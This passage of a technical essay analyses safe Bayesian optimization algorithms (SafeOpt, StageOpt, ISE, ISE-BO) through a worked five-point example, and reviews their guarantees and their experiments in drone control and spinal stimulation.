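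The algorithm now picks the measurement that could certify x = 4, although the system has not changed. In millimetres, the safety widths would be 16, 4 and 12, and SafeOpt would choose x = 1 again. It chooses x = 3 if the conversion multiplies the safety values by less than 0.875, because 0.875 × 1.6 = 1.4. The effect can be large in practice, since converting an angular speed from radians per second to degrees per second makes its interval about 57 times as wide.

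Berkenkamp and colleagues recommend either rescaling the data or scaling each width by the function's prior variance. The units cancel only if each width is divided by the prior standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Dividing by the variance would reverse the effect of the units, so expressing the same function in smaller numbers would make its scaled width larger.

If both functions have a prior standard deviation of 1 in the original units, the scaled widths at x = 1 and x = 3 are 1.6 and 1.4, and SafeOpt measures x = 1 whatever the units. If the safety function's prior standard deviation is 1.2 instead, the scaled safety width at x = 1 is 1.33, and SafeOpt measures x = 3. Rescaling removes the dependence on units, but the choice still depends on how much the user expects each function to vary. The accuracy ε needs rescaling too, since a tolerance of 0.1 may be tight for one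 function and very loose for another.

### Border points that cannot matter

Rescaling doesn't address the other weakness, which is that the definition of an expander ignores the objective at the point to be certified. SafeOpt treats x = 1 and x = 3 as equally valid expanders and chooses between them by interval width, although only x = 3 can lead to a better optimum.

In the example, the mistake wastes only one measurement. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, that measurement narrows the safety interval at x = 1 from 1.6 to about 0.39, and SafeOpt then moves on to x = 3. It would waste many more if the row continued to the left with 20 more points, all with upper bounds on the objective below 1.0. Each newly certified point would become part of the border, where the intervals are wide, and SafeOpt would keep expanding the safe set to the left. In two or more dimensions, the border contains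 many more points, and a large part of it can be useless.

This waste also follows from the convergence guarantee. The stopping rule requires every expander to have an interval no wider than ε, so SafeOpt can't finish until it has certified the whole reachable safe set, including regions that can't contain the optimum. The problem can also arise with a single function, if the upper bound at the uncertified point is below the best value already guaranteed. If the safety intervals in the example also describe the objective, however, x = 1 is a sensible choice, because the value at x = 0 could be as high as 1.9.

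### What a wrong Lipschitz constant does to the expanders

SafeOpt uses the constant L to test for expanders as well as for safety, so a wrong value affects which points it measures even before it certifies any new points as safe.

Suppose the user raises L to 1.5 in the five-point example, with x = 1, 2 and 3 already certified. From x = 3, the expander test now gives 1.4 − 1.5 = −0.1 at x = 4, so x = 3, the useful expander, no longer qualifies. From x = 1, the test gives 1.7 − 1.5 = 0.2 at x = 0, so x = 1, the useless expander, still qualifies. SafeOpt will eventually measure x = 3 anyway because it is a maximizer, but even the highest plausible safety value there would not certify x = 4. With L = 1.8, no expanders are left, and SafeOpt only searches among the three certified points.

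If L is too low, more points qualify as expanders. With L = 0.6, x = 2 becomes an expander as well, because 1.4 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.2. This is dangerous if the true slope can be as steep as 1. The safety value could then be 1.4 at x = 2 and −0.6 at x = 4, and accurate measurements at x = 2 would lead SafeOpt to certify x = 4 as safe when it is not.

With L = 0.5, the Lipschitz test certifies all five points immediately, so there are no expanders. The maximizers are now x = 2, 3 and 4. The widest interval among them is the safety interval at x = 4, with a width of 3.2, so SafeOpt would measure x = 4 next. A low L is particularly harmful with the widest-interval rule because the points certified by mistake tend to be the least certain.

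### Finding expanders without a Lipschitz constant

Sui and colleagues suggested that, in practice, a user could certify points as safe from the confidence intervals alone by setting L to infinity. Taken literally, this would leave no expanders, because u_s(x) − L·d(x, x') would be negative for every other point x'. A version that uses only the confidence intervals therefore needs a different test for expanders.

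Berkenkamp and colleagues solved this with a hypothetical measurement. To test whether x is an expander, the algorithm adds an artificial data point at x, with the value u_s(x) and no noise. It recomputes the model and checks whether the lower safety bound at any uncertified point has risen to the threshold. If so, x is an expander. The algorithm then discards the artificial point. The test is optimistic because it assumes a result at the top of the interval and ignores the noise in a real measurement.

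The result depends on ρ, the correlation that the current model assigns to the safety values at x and x'. Adding the artificial point changes the lower bound at x' to

μ(x') + βσ(x')·(ρ − √(1 − ρ²)).

At x = 4 in the example, the mean is 0.3 and βσ is 1.6. If the correlation between x = 3 and x = 4 is 0.7, the hypothetical result raises the mean at x = 4 to 1.42 and the lower bound to 0.28, so x = 3 is an expander. If the correlation is 0.5, the new lower bound is −0.29, and a single measurement at x = 3 can't certify x = 4 as safe. The kernel and the data, instead of L, now determine how far from the measured point a good result can certify safety.

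Recomputing the model for every certified point takes a lot of computation, but most of it is unnecessary. An expander only affects the choice if its interval is wider than the widest one in M. The algorithm can therefore check the other certified points in order of decreasing width and stop when it finds an expander or when the widths fall below the widest in M. In the example, it would only need to check x = 1.

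### The quadrotor experiments

For the quadrotor's two gains, Berkenkamp and colleagues set β to 2. Since a single function measured both performance and safety, the choice of units didn't matter. The kernel's length scale was 0.05 for both gains, so a change of 0.05 to 0.1 could greatly affect performance. The prior standard deviation was 5 percent of the initial controller's performance, and the noise was 10 percent.

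They fixed these values before the first flight. Bayesian optimization often re-estimates such values during the run, but because the algorithm chooses its own data, the estimates can be poor enough to make the confidence intervals wrong.

The 30 flights moved from the starting gains to a wider search and then to the best gains, as expected from the selection rule. The optimized controller responded quickly and smoothly to the one-metre change in position.

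A second experiment showed why safety needed a function separate from performance. The controller now had a time constant, which set how aggressively it reacted, and a damping ratio. The objective was to minimize position error during the same manoeuvre. When the only safety condition was a minimum level of performance, the algorithm moved to time constants as low as 0.3, because aggressive controllers tracked the target well. These controllers also amplified the measurement noise, and the run ended with a serious crash.

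Berkenkamp and colleagues then added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on the angular velocity. The algorithm stopped expanding the safe set before it broke this limit. It increased the damping instead of reducing the time constant further, and this allowed slightly faster reactions within the limit. The crash was therefore due to a badly chosen safety function, and no acquisition rule could have prevented it.

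They also tuned the controller for flying a circle with a radius of one metre, with limits on the average position error and the angular velocity. Starting at 1 metre per second, they increased the speed in steps and used a kernel that carried information from one speed to the next. They reached 1.8 metres per second without measuring any unsafe settings. At that speed the best time constants were longer, because the aggressive settings that had worked at 1 metre per second were now unsafe.

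These experiments show that the method works on real hardware and that a laptop can choose each new setting in less than a second. They don't show how much the widest-interval rule contributed, because no other safe acquisition rule was tested on the vehicle. The lack of unsafe flights is only limited evidence for the safety guarantee, because the experiments used β = 2.

### Recent papers that keep the rule

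*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) calls SafeOpt's use of confidence bounds the most popular way to identify the safe set. The bounds have also attracted the most criticism. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that no earlier SafeOpt-type implementation known to its authors used a theoretically valid β. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 change how the algorithm computes its bounds or certifies points, but their versions still measure the most uncertain point in M ∪ G.

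*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) extends LoSBO to several safety functions with an algorithm called MCLoSBO. Like LoSBO, MCLoSBO uses the confidence intervals only to choose among the certified points. It defines M and G as SafeOpt-MC does and next measures the point with the greatest uncertainty across all functions.

*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) addresses noise that is occasionally extreme or varies from one setting to another. Its algorithm draws many samples from a model of the noise, takes the largest as a bound on the real noise, and calculates β from such bounds. It replaces L·d(x, x') with the function's norm multiplied by a distance derived from the kernel, so the user has to know the norm instead of L. The selection rule is unchanged.

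In a simulation, they tuned two parameters of a robot arm over 200 iterations without breaking the safety limit. They also showed that standard intervals led to unsafe measurements when the noise was heavy-tailed. That comparison is less informative than it looks, because they set the standard method's assumed noise to about 0.00001. At a setting of 0.5, the actual noise had a standard deviation of about 0.11, so even noise of that size without heavy tails would have made the intervals much too narrow.

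Their change also affects the convergence argument. The formula for β takes the square root of the sum of the squared noise bounds from all past measurements, so β grows about as fast as the square root of the number of measurements. As a result, repeated measurements can't narrow an interval much below the size of the noise. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established the growth rate needed for the search to finish in a finite time.

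*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) replaces μ ± βσ. Its method samples many complete functions that fit the data and uses their lowest and highest values at each point as the bounds there. This allows for functions with sudden jumps, which a standard Gaussian process represents poorly, but the guarantee depends on sampling from the right family of functions. The method tuned a Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings from a rotating arm, for 20 iterations without a safety violation.

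Their algorithm still measures the most uncertain point in M ∪ G, but it defines the expanders as the certified points closest to uncertified ones. With the intervals from the five-point example, the expanders would again be x = 1 and x = 3, and the algorithm would still measure x = 1 first.

Researchers have also applied the rule to other kinds of problem. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses SafeOpt-MC's maximizers, expanders and choice of the most uncertain point to adjust a wireless network's settings, where expansion may mean trying settings with poorer coverage. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) handles safety constraints that are only partly observed. It replaces the usual confidence intervals with Bayesian credible intervals and chooses the measurement that most reduces the uncertainty about the objective or the constraint, whichever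 is greater. If the objective and the constraint have different units, that comparison needs the same rescaling as in SafeOpt-MC.

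## StageOpt: expand first, optimize afterwards

At every step, SafeOpt compares an interval on the objective with an interval on safety, so a change of units can change its choice. StageOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2018, avoids this comparison by using the first part of the budget to expand the certified set and the rest to optimize inside it.

### A run on the five-point example

StageOpt updates its intervals, certified set and expanders in the same way as SafeOpt. In stage one, it measures the expander with the widest safety interval and ignores the maximizers. In stage two, it runs GP-UCB over the certified points and ignores the expanders. A stage-two measurement can still certify a new point, but Sui and colleagues consider this unlikely.

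In the five-point example, the expanders are x = 1 and x = 3, with safety widths of 1.6 and 1.2, so stage one begins at x = 1, as SafeOpt does. Suppose the true safety values at these points are 0.9 and 1.2, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and every reading equals the true value. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that a measurement gives no information about other points. With L = 1, x = 3 certifies x = 4 once its lower bound reaches 1.0, and x = 1 stops being an expander once its upper bound falls below 1.0.

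| Trial | Point | New safety interval | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | x = 1 | [0.71, 1.09] | none |
| 2 | x = 3 | [0.97, 1.35] | none |
| 3 | x = 1 | [0.76, 1.04] | none |
| 4 | x = 3 | [1.04, 1.32] | certifies x = 4 |
| 5 | x = 1 | [0.79, 1.01] | none |
| 6 | x = 1 | [0.801, 0.999] | no expanders left |

Stage two starts at trial 7, when GP-UCB measures x = 4, where the upper bound on the objective is 3.5. Four of the six trials in stage one were spent at x = 1. Measuring there could only have shown that x = 0 is safe, and x = 0 can't be the best point.

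Under the same assumptions, and with objective values of 0.3, 1.4 and 1.6 at x = 1, 2 and 3, SafeOpt reaches x = 4 on its sixth trial. Once certified, x = 4 has the widest interval, so SafeOpt measures it next. StageOpt has to finish measuring x = 1 first.

Converting the safety values from centimetres to decimetres makes SafeOpt start at x = 3 instead. StageOpt still starts at x = 1, because the conversion shrinks both safety widths by the same factor. Its choice doesn't depend on the units, but in this example it is the poor choice.

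### When to stop expanding

In theory, stage one ends when every expander's safety interval is narrower than ε, or after a fixed number of trials T₀ at the latest. With ε = 0.3, stage one in the example would end after trial 4, when the only remaining expander, x = 1, has an interval 0.28 wide. StageOpt would then measure x = 4 at trial 5, before SafeOpt does. But a large ε can end the expansion too early. With ε = 0.4, stage one would end after trial 2, before StageOpt had certified x = 4.

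Anyone who implements this test should check its direction, because the pseudocode in the conference version of Sui and colleagues' paper has the two branches swapped. As written, it optimizes while the intervals are wide and expands once they are narrow. Another version of the paper has the branches of the main algorithm in the right order.

The StageOpt experiments used a simpler criterion. Stage one ended when the certified set had not grown for 10 iterations, or after 80 of the 100 iterations. This criterion needs no ε, but it usually takes 10 measurements to confirm that growth has stopped. It can also end stage one too soon. With β = 2 and noise of 0.1, it can take 16 measurements at a single point to narrow the confidence interval there to a width of 0.1, and the certified set may not grow during any of them.

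### What the two theorems guarantee

The theorem for stage one has the same form as SafeOpt's guarantee, with the same constant C and with N again counting the points that would be reachable with perfect measurements. Suppose the confidence intervals use a valid β and stage one lasts long enough that

T₀ / (β²γ) ≥ C(N + 1) / ε².

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every measured point is safe and the certified set contains the whole reachable safe set for accuracy ε.

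The factor 1/ε² comes from the noise. An interval's width falls with the inverse square root of the number of measurements, so halving ε takes four times as many measurements. The factor N + 1 comes from the same worst case as in SafeOpt's proof, where the certified set grows by only one point at a time. With the figures used earlier for SafeOpt, each new point can take 31,200 trials.

N counts grid points, so replacing a 25 × 25 grid with a 50 × 50 one roughly quadruples the bound, even though the safety function is the same. This is a weakness of the proof, because neighbouring points on a fine grid are so strongly correlated that the algorithm doesn't have to measure each one separately.

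The theorem for stage two concerns the best value f* within the set from stage one. If stage two lasts T₁ trials, and β and γ now refer to the objective, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at least one measured point is within ζ of f* once

4√2 · β√(γ/T₁) ≤ ζ.

The upper bound at the point that GP-UCB measures is always at least f*, so the value there can fall short of f* by at most the width of its interval, 2βσ(x). The sum of these widths grows roughly with √T₁, so their average falls below ζ, and at least one measured point must have a value within ζ of f*. The user can find such a point by choosing the measured point with the highest lower bound, because the lower bound at the trial with the narrowest interval was within ζ of f*.

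This second bound doesn't include the size of the certified set. With β = 3, γ = 20 and ζ = 0.1, the bound is 576,000 trials whether the set has five points or 600.

Sui and colleagues describe StageOpt as more efficient than algorithms that alternate between expansion and optimization, but the theorems support this only in part. With one safety function, SafeOpt's γ has to cover two measurements per trial, while the γ for StageOpt's first stage covers only one. If that doubles SafeOpt's γ to 40, its bound for 600 reachable points is about 37 million trials, against 19 million for both stages of StageOpt. For five reachable points, SafeOpt has the lower bound, at 374,000 trials against 763,000 for StageOpt. The bounds are so loose that comparing them gives little indication of which algorithm is faster in practice.

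### What the separation makes possible

StageOpt never compares an objective width with a safety width, so a user can optimize gripping force under a temperature limit without converting between newtons and degrees. If there are several safety functions, however, stage one looks for the widest interval of any of them at any expander, so a user with limits on both temperature and pressure still has to rescale them.

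The stages can also use different kinds of measurement. Sui and colleagues give the example of a clinical trial in which doctors use stage one to test only whether a stimulus is comfortable, not how well it works. This saves effort if the objective is slow or expensive to measure. If measuring the objective takes no extra effort, it is worth recording in stage one. In the worked example, the two measurements at x = 3 would have narrowed the objective interval there to about [1.46, 1.74], and stage two could have skipped that point.

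In stage two, the objective doesn't even have to be a number. Patients often find it easier to say which of two treatments worked better than to score each one. Sui and colleagues model such an answer as random, with the probability of preferring a to b given by

1 / (1 + exp(f(b) − f(a))).

The patient prefers the better treatment 55 percent of the time if the objective values are 1.6 and 1.4, and 73 percent of the time if they are 2.0 and 1.0. An algorithm designed for such comparisons can then replace GP-UCB. Certifying safety still requires numerical measurements, because the test depends on the distance to the threshold.

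### How it compared with SafeOpt

The experiments used random functions on a 25 × 25 grid, with either one safety function or three. For each setting, Sui and colleagues drew 30 combinations of objective and safety functions and ran both algorithms for 100 iterations from each of 10 random safe seeds. They also tested preference feedback with one safety function, comparing each point with the previous one.

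The StageOpt paper includes a third algorithm, constrained expected improvement, in one comparison. This algorithm chooses the point with the largest expected improvement over the best value so far, and it limits the risk of each step separately. Its failure probability was limited to 0.001 per step, to match a failure probability of 0.1 over the whole run. With this limit, it explored so cautiously that it failed to find the optimum. A limit of 0.001 requires the mean to lie about 3.1 standard deviations above the threshold. The paper doesn't state the β used for StageOpt and SafeOpt, so it's hard to tell whether the limit was fair.

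StageOpt and SafeOpt performed similarly with one safety function. Sui and colleagues report "some similarity" between the two across the settings, but conclude that StageOpt expanded the safe region at least as fast as SafeOpt and found a good point sooner. They plot the results as curves and don't give numbers for the difference.

The choice of scales may account for part of this advantage. The amplitude of the safety functions was a tenth of the objective's, so before any data the objective intervals were ten times as wide as the safety intervals. SafeOpt's largest width is then nearly always an objective width, so it picks expanders by how uncertain their objective is, which is unrelated to how much they could expand the safe set. Berkenkamp and colleagues had already recommended rescaling the widths, but Sui and colleagues don't report doing so for SafeOpt. Their results apply to users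 who leave the scales as they are, and don't show that StageOpt would beat a properly scaled SafeOpt.

StageOpt also optimizes differently from SafeOpt. It uses GP-UCB, which selects points with high upper bounds, while SafeOpt measures the most uncertain candidate even if its value is probably mediocre. Sui and colleagues attribute StageOpt's better choices to GP-UCB. An algorithm could use GP-UCB and still alternate between expanding and optimizing, but they didn't test one, so their experiments can't show whether doing all the expansion first helps.

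The reachable regions may also have been small. A point counted as safe if its safety value was at least half a standard deviation above the function's mean, which is true of about 31 percent of points for a typical function. If the three safety functions were independent, only about 3 percent of the grid, or 18 points, would meet all three thresholds on average. Sui and colleagues report that StageOpt found the reachable region quickly in most cases, and a short first stage delays optimization only slightly. They also report that two other optimizers did about as well as GP-UCB in stage two.

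### The spinal stimulation trial

The clinical trial with the tetraplegic patient tested StageOpt on a much harder problem. The aim was to restore the patient's grip by stimulating the spinal cord through an array of 32 electrodes. StageOpt used preference feedback to choose the pattern of active electrodes. For each pattern, the researchers exhaustively searched a narrow range of stimulation frequencies and strengths.

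None of the 564 trials tested an unsafe pattern. The physicians were confident that the algorithm had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials. After about 400 trials, a smoothed curve of the results rose above the physician's best choice and stayed there.

The trial shows that the method is practical with a patient, and the absence of unsafe patterns is encouraging. The trial is weaker evidence for the two-stage rule, because it included only one patient and no rival algorithm. The model also assumed that the patient's response to stimulation stayed the same throughout the ten weeks, a limitation that Sui and colleagues acknowledge. If the patient's grip improved through training or recovery, later patterns would have looked better than earlier ones regardless of what the algorithm chose.

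A long expansion phase can also delay improvement. Here, the results exceeded what the physician had already achieved only after about 70 percent of the trials.

### If the budget runs out first

The main objection to StageOpt is that a short run may end before stage two begins, leaving the user with a map of safe settings but little search for the best one. A long stage one is also a drawback when the result of every trial matters. In the example, with a value of 2.0 at x = 4, the average regret over the first six trials is 1.27 for StageOpt and 0.8 for SafeOpt.

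This objection also applies to SafeOpt, which begins with almost pure exploration too. Sui and colleagues left the first 40 iterations out of their plots because both algorithms expanded the safe region similarly during them, so the plots can't show which algorithm is better for a user who can run only 30 trials.

One reply is to stop expanding once expansion can no longer help. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) extended the two-stage approach to problems such as a rover exploring Mars, where the algorithm can measure only places it can reach by a safe path and leave again. Its algorithm, SNO-MDP, first expands the safe region and then maximizes the total reward. An optional early-stopping rule ends the expansion when the best plan, judged optimistically, stays inside the certified region. In the five-point example, a similar rule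 would end stage one after trial 4, because x = 0 is then the only uncertified point and its objective is at most 0.8.

By contrast, *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) keeps a full expansion phase. Its algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, visits the expander with the widest safety interval, or the most uncertain certified state if there are no expanders. The phase ends only when the intervals at all certified states are narrow enough, a stricter condition than StageOpt's, which covers only the expanders. The algorithm replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements, which makes each update very fast but leaves an error that more data can't remove. In the paper's setting, no interval can become narrower than 0.16.

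On a map of Martian terrain, Murali and colleagues report a mean reward of 0.981 for the final policy, against 0.567 for SNO-MDP with early stopping, and 1,979 certified states against 674. The figure of 1,979 can't be a count of distinct places, because the map had only 40 × 40 = 1,600 cells and a sixth of them were unsafe. The reward gap could mean that SNO-MDP stopped expanding too early, but the two methods also used different models and settings. On a smaller synthetic map, both reached similar rewards. Murali and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs more measurements, which matters more than computing time when each trial is expensive.

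Early stopping doesn't help with poor results during expansion. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) object that expanding first wastes trials on regions unrelated to the task, and that the usual guarantees cover only the final result, however bad the earlier trials were. Their algorithm, SOOPER, has no separate phases. It maximizes the expected reward plus a bonus for visiting uncertain states, and switches to a cautious policy, known to be safe, whenever continuing might break the safety limit. They prove that its average regret tends to zero, which a guarantee on the final result alone doesn't ensure. But none of the three rival algorithms in their main experiments had an expansion phase, so those experiments don't test the objection directly.

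In earlier experiments, however, exploring first worked better on tasks where rewards are rare. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) used a fixed number of episodes only to reduce the model's uncertainty within the safe set, then pursued the reward. This did much better than pursuing the reward from the start on three navigation tasks that gave a reward only at the goal, and on a pole-balancing task it also beat an algorithm that added an uncertainty bonus to the reward. A reward that is zero almost everywhere gives the algorithm no direction, so ignoring it at first loses little. The paper also proves a bound that grows with 1/ε², like StageOpt's, but with the number of expansion steps instead of the number of reachable points.

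Given these results, I think the choice should depend on the task. An expansion phase makes sense when measurements of the objective give little information about where to look, or when only the final setting matters and the measurement budget is large. A full expansion is harder to justify when early measurements of the objective are informative. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) describes full exploration followed by optimization as the naive solution and proposes an algorithm that reduces uncertainty only where doing so is essential for good performance.

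The objection does not apply when a larger set is itself the goal. In *Active Flow Expansion for Out-of-Distribution Discovery*, Lee, De Santi and colleagues (2026) expand the range of valid molecules and proteins that a generative model can produce, with no optimization stage. Their method generates candidates whose validity is uncertain, has each one checked, and retrains the model on the valid ones. For therapeutic peptides, the number of distinct groups of valid designs rose from 44 to 358, compared with 60 for the better of two methods that retrained the model on its ordinary output. The analysis uses the same kind of reachable set as StageOpt's, but the only consequence of an invalid design is a failed check, so the method can test candidates that a safe optimizer would have to avoid.

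## Choosing the point that tells most about safety

SafeOpt and StageOpt choose between expanders by the width of the interval at the expander itself. But the purpose of measuring an expander is to learn about some other point that isn't certified yet, and measuring a point x with a wide interval may reveal little about its neighbours. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022) proposed information-theoretic safe exploration (ISE), which measures the certified point x that should reveal most about whether some point z is safe. Bottero and colleagues later combined ISE with max-value entropy search (MES) to get a complete optimizer, ISE-BO.

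### The expected gain from one measurement

ISE starts from a yes-or-no variable for each point z, "z is safe", which is true if s(z) ≥ 0. Write r = μ(z)/σ(z) for the number of standard deviations between the model's mean at z and the threshold. The probability that z is unsafe is then p = Ψ(−r), where Ψ is again the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian, and the entropy of the variable is

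H(z) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The entropy is highest, at ln 2 or 0.693 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms), when safe and unsafe are equally likely. It falls towards zero as the probability that the point is safe approaches 0 or 1. At x = 4 in the five-point example, the mean is 0.3 and σ is 0.8, so r = 0.375, p = 0.354 and the entropy is 0.650 nats.

The value of measuring x is the expected fall in this entropy, averaged over the results y that the measurement might return:

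gain(x, z) = H(z) − E[H(z) after measuring y at x].

This is the mutual information between the measurement and the yes-or-no variable. The average has no closed form, so Bottero and colleagues replace the entropy with an exponential function:

H(z) ≈ ln 2 · exp(−c₁r²), with c₁ = 1/(π ln 2) ≈ 0.459.

For small r, the exact entropy and the approximation are both close to ln 2 − r²/π, because c₁ was chosen to make them match there. They also stay close at larger r. At r = 1, the exact entropy is 0.437 and the approximation is 0.438, and at r = 2.25 the values are 0.066 and 0.068.

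The average is now easy to compute. Let ρ be the model's current correlation between s(x) and s(z), and let

q = ρ²σ²(x) / (σ²(x) + τ²),

where τ is the standard deviation of the noise. A measurement at x reduces the variance at z from σ²(z) to (1 − q)σ²(z), whatever the result. It also shifts the mean at z by a random amount with variance qσ²(z). Averaging the exponential over this Gaussian shift gives

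gain(x, z) = ln 2 · [exp(−c₁r²) − √((1 − q)/(1 + c₂q)) · exp(−c₁r²/(1 + c₂q))],

with c₂ = 2c₁ − 1 ≈ −0.082. ISE then measures

next x = the certified x that maximizes gain(x, z) over all z in the domain.

The gain grows with q, so a measurement at x is more informative if x correlates strongly with z and the noise is small compared with the uncertainty at x. The gain also grows with the entropy at z, so measurements target points whose safety is uncertain rather than points that are almost certainly safe or unsafe.

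The rule allows z to be any point, including x itself. Early in a run, the best z usually lies outside the certified set, where the entropy is high. Once the algorithm has learned what it can about those points, the largest gains come from inside the set, and ISE measures there too.

The rule rates each x by the most information a measurement there would give about any single z. A measurement that gives a little information about twenty points can therefore rank below one that gives slightly more about one point. Bottero and colleagues considered averaging the gain over the whole domain, but the integral this requires has no closed form. They expect the difference to be small because the functions are smooth, so a measurement that is informative about one z is also informative about the points around it.

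### The gains in the five-point example

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Under the current model, the safety values at x = 1 and x = 0 have a correlation of 0.6, those at x = 3 and x = 4 have a correlation of 0.8, and all other pairs are uncorrelated. The two uncertified points have the same mean and σ, so both have an entropy of 0.650.

At x = 3, σ is 0.3, so q = 0.64 × 0.09/0.10 = 0.576. Measuring there lowers the expected entropy at x = 4 to 0.432, a gain of 0.218. At x = 1, σ is 0.4, so q = 0.36 × 0.16/0.17 = 0.339 and the gain about x = 0 is 0.115.

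| Measured point | Safety width | Gain about x = 0 | Gain about x = 4 | Gain about itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x = 1 | 1.6 | 0.115 | 0 | 0.054 |
| x = 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.000 |
| x = 3 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.218 | 0.020 |

ISE therefore measures x = 3, although x = 1 has the wider interval. A reading of 1.2 at x = 3 would raise the mean at x = 4 to 1.07 and reduce σ there to 0.52, giving a lower bound of 0.03. Under the posterior-only test that ISE uses, this one measurement would be enough to certify x = 4 as safe.

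SafeOpt and StageOpt would also measure x = 3 if they used SafeOpt's hypothetical-measurement test for expanders, so the information measure is not the only reason for this choice. The test also relies on the correlations. Even the best plausible result at x = 1 would leave the lower bound at x = 0 at −0.02, so x = 1 would not be an expander.

ISE still gives x = 1 a gain of 0.115, because a measurement there could show that x = 0 is probably unsafe. Evidence that a point is unsafe reduces the entropy, just as evidence that it is safe does. For example, a reading of 0.2 at x = 3 would make x = 4 unsafe with a probability of 95 percent and reduce the entropy there to 0.20, but it wouldn't enlarge the certified set. The algorithm could use that result to stop trying to expand in that direction, but a user who only wants a larger safe set would value it less than evidence that x = 4 is safe.

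Measurements at certified points can also reduce uncertainty at other points only to a limit. *Transductive Active Learning* (Hübotter, Treven and colleagues, 2024) defines the irreducible uncertainty at a point as the variance that would remain if the function were known exactly wherever the algorithm can measure. At x = 4, σ cannot fall below 0.48, however often the algorithm measures x = 3. With β = 2, the mean at x = 4 must therefore reach 0.96 before the point can be certified, which requires a true safety value of about 1.11 at x = 3.

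Hübotter and colleagues study a related rule that chooses the measurement that gives the most information about the function's values at a chosen set of target points. In the example, measuring x = 3 provides 0.43 nats of information about the value of s(4). If the mean at x = 4 were 3.0, that point would almost certainly be safe. The measurement would still provide 0.43 nats about s(4), but the ISE gain would drop to at most about 0.001. Because ISE uses a yes-or-no variable for safety, it avoids measurements that would only refine the safety value of a point that is already clearly safe.

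### Informative about safety, whatever the objective

The ISE formula does not include the objective, so ISE selects the point that is most informative about safety, which may not help find the optimum. In the example, it picked the useful point only because x = 3 happened to have the higher correlation with its uncertified neighbour.

If both correlations are 0.8, the gain at x = 1 rises to 0.231 and ISE measures x = 1 instead, the same poor choice that SafeOpt and StageOpt make. It does so whenever the correlation between x = 1 and x = 0 is above about 0.78.

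The same problem appears one step later with the original correlations. After the reading of 1.2 at x = 3 certifies x = 4, the largest information gain from measuring x = 4 is 0.084, and it concerns the safety of x = 4 itself. The gain at x = 1 is still 0.115, so ISE measures x = 1 next, even though the objective at x = 4 could be as high as 3.5.

The formula doesn't contain β either, so the points ISE favors aren't always the ones closest to being certified as safe. With β = 2, a point that is 1.9 standard deviations above the threshold narrowly fails the test, but its entropy is only 0.13. A point with even odds of being safe has an entropy of 0.69, so ISE tends to study that point first, even if it is much further from being certified.

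The gap grows with β. With β = 4, a point at 3.9 standard deviations has an entropy below 0.001. In the example of Fiedler and colleagues, a valid β was above 10, and a point just short of 10 standard deviations has an approximate entropy of about 10⁻²⁰. The formula therefore assigns almost no value to the measurements that would certify such a point as safe. Bottero and colleagues set β to 2 in all their 2022 experiments. The effect is mild at that value, so those experiments don't show how ISE behaves with a valid β.

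### ISE-BO: the larger of two gains

To search for the optimum as well, Bottero and colleagues give each certified point a second score, the MES gain about the highest objective value in the certified set. ISE-BO takes the larger of the two scores:

next x = the certified x that maximizes max{ISE gain at x, MES gain at x}.

For a sampled highest value of m = 1.8, the example gives these scores.

| Point | ISE gain | MES gain | Larger gain |
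| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x = 1 | 0.115 | 0.000 | 0.115 |
| x = 2 | 0.000 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| x = 3 | 0.218 | 0.469 | 0.469 |

ISE-BO measures x = 3, this time mainly for its objective value. The second score also corrects the next step. Once x = 4 is certified, its objective has a mean of 2.0 and a σ of 0.75, so its MES gain for m = 2.5 is 0.43. This exceeds the 0.115 at x = 1, so ISE-BO measures x = 4.

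In the altered example, where the objective interval at x = 3 is [0.2, 0.9], restricted MES stalled at x = 2. With m = 1.8, the MES gain at x = 2 is still 0.078, but the ISE gain at x = 3 is larger, at 0.218. ISE-BO therefore measures x = 3, and that measurement can certify x = 4 as safe.

ISE-BO scores a point by the larger of its two gains, not their sum, so serving both purposes doesn't raise a point's score. It chooses a point with gains of 0 and 0.22 over one with gains of 0.20 and 0.21. ISE-BO also can't directly determine that x = 0 is irrelevant, because the MES gain only concerns points that are already certified. When the MES gains are small, the algorithm can still measure useless parts of the border.

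### Whether the two gains are comparable

Both gains are in nats, and in the usual case they have the same maximum, ln 2. The ISE gain can't exceed ln 2 because that is the maximum entropy of a yes-or-no variable. The MES gain for one sampled m depends only on θ, the number of standard deviations by which m exceeds the point's mean objective. It equals ln 2 at θ = 0 and falls as θ increases. It exceeds ln 2 only if m is below the mean, which makes θ negative. At θ = −1, for example, it is 1.08.

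Neither gain depends on the units. If the user converts the safety values from centimetres to decimetres, μ, σ and τ all shrink by a factor of ten, so r and q stay the same. The gains in the example remain 0.115 and 0.218, whereas the same conversion changed SafeOpt's choice from x = 1 to x = 3. θ also does not depend on the units of the objective. This assumes that the user also converts the prior variance and the noise.

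Bottero and colleagues nevertheless write that the comparison works best when the objective and the constraint share the same scale. They don't explain why, but the treatment of noise may be part of the reason. The MES formula in their paper omits noise, so its value doesn't fall just because the interval narrows. If m is half a standard deviation above the mean at x = 2, the formula gives 0.50 nats whether σ is 0.2 or 0.02, although with σ at 0.02 the measurement could change the best known value by only a few hundredths.

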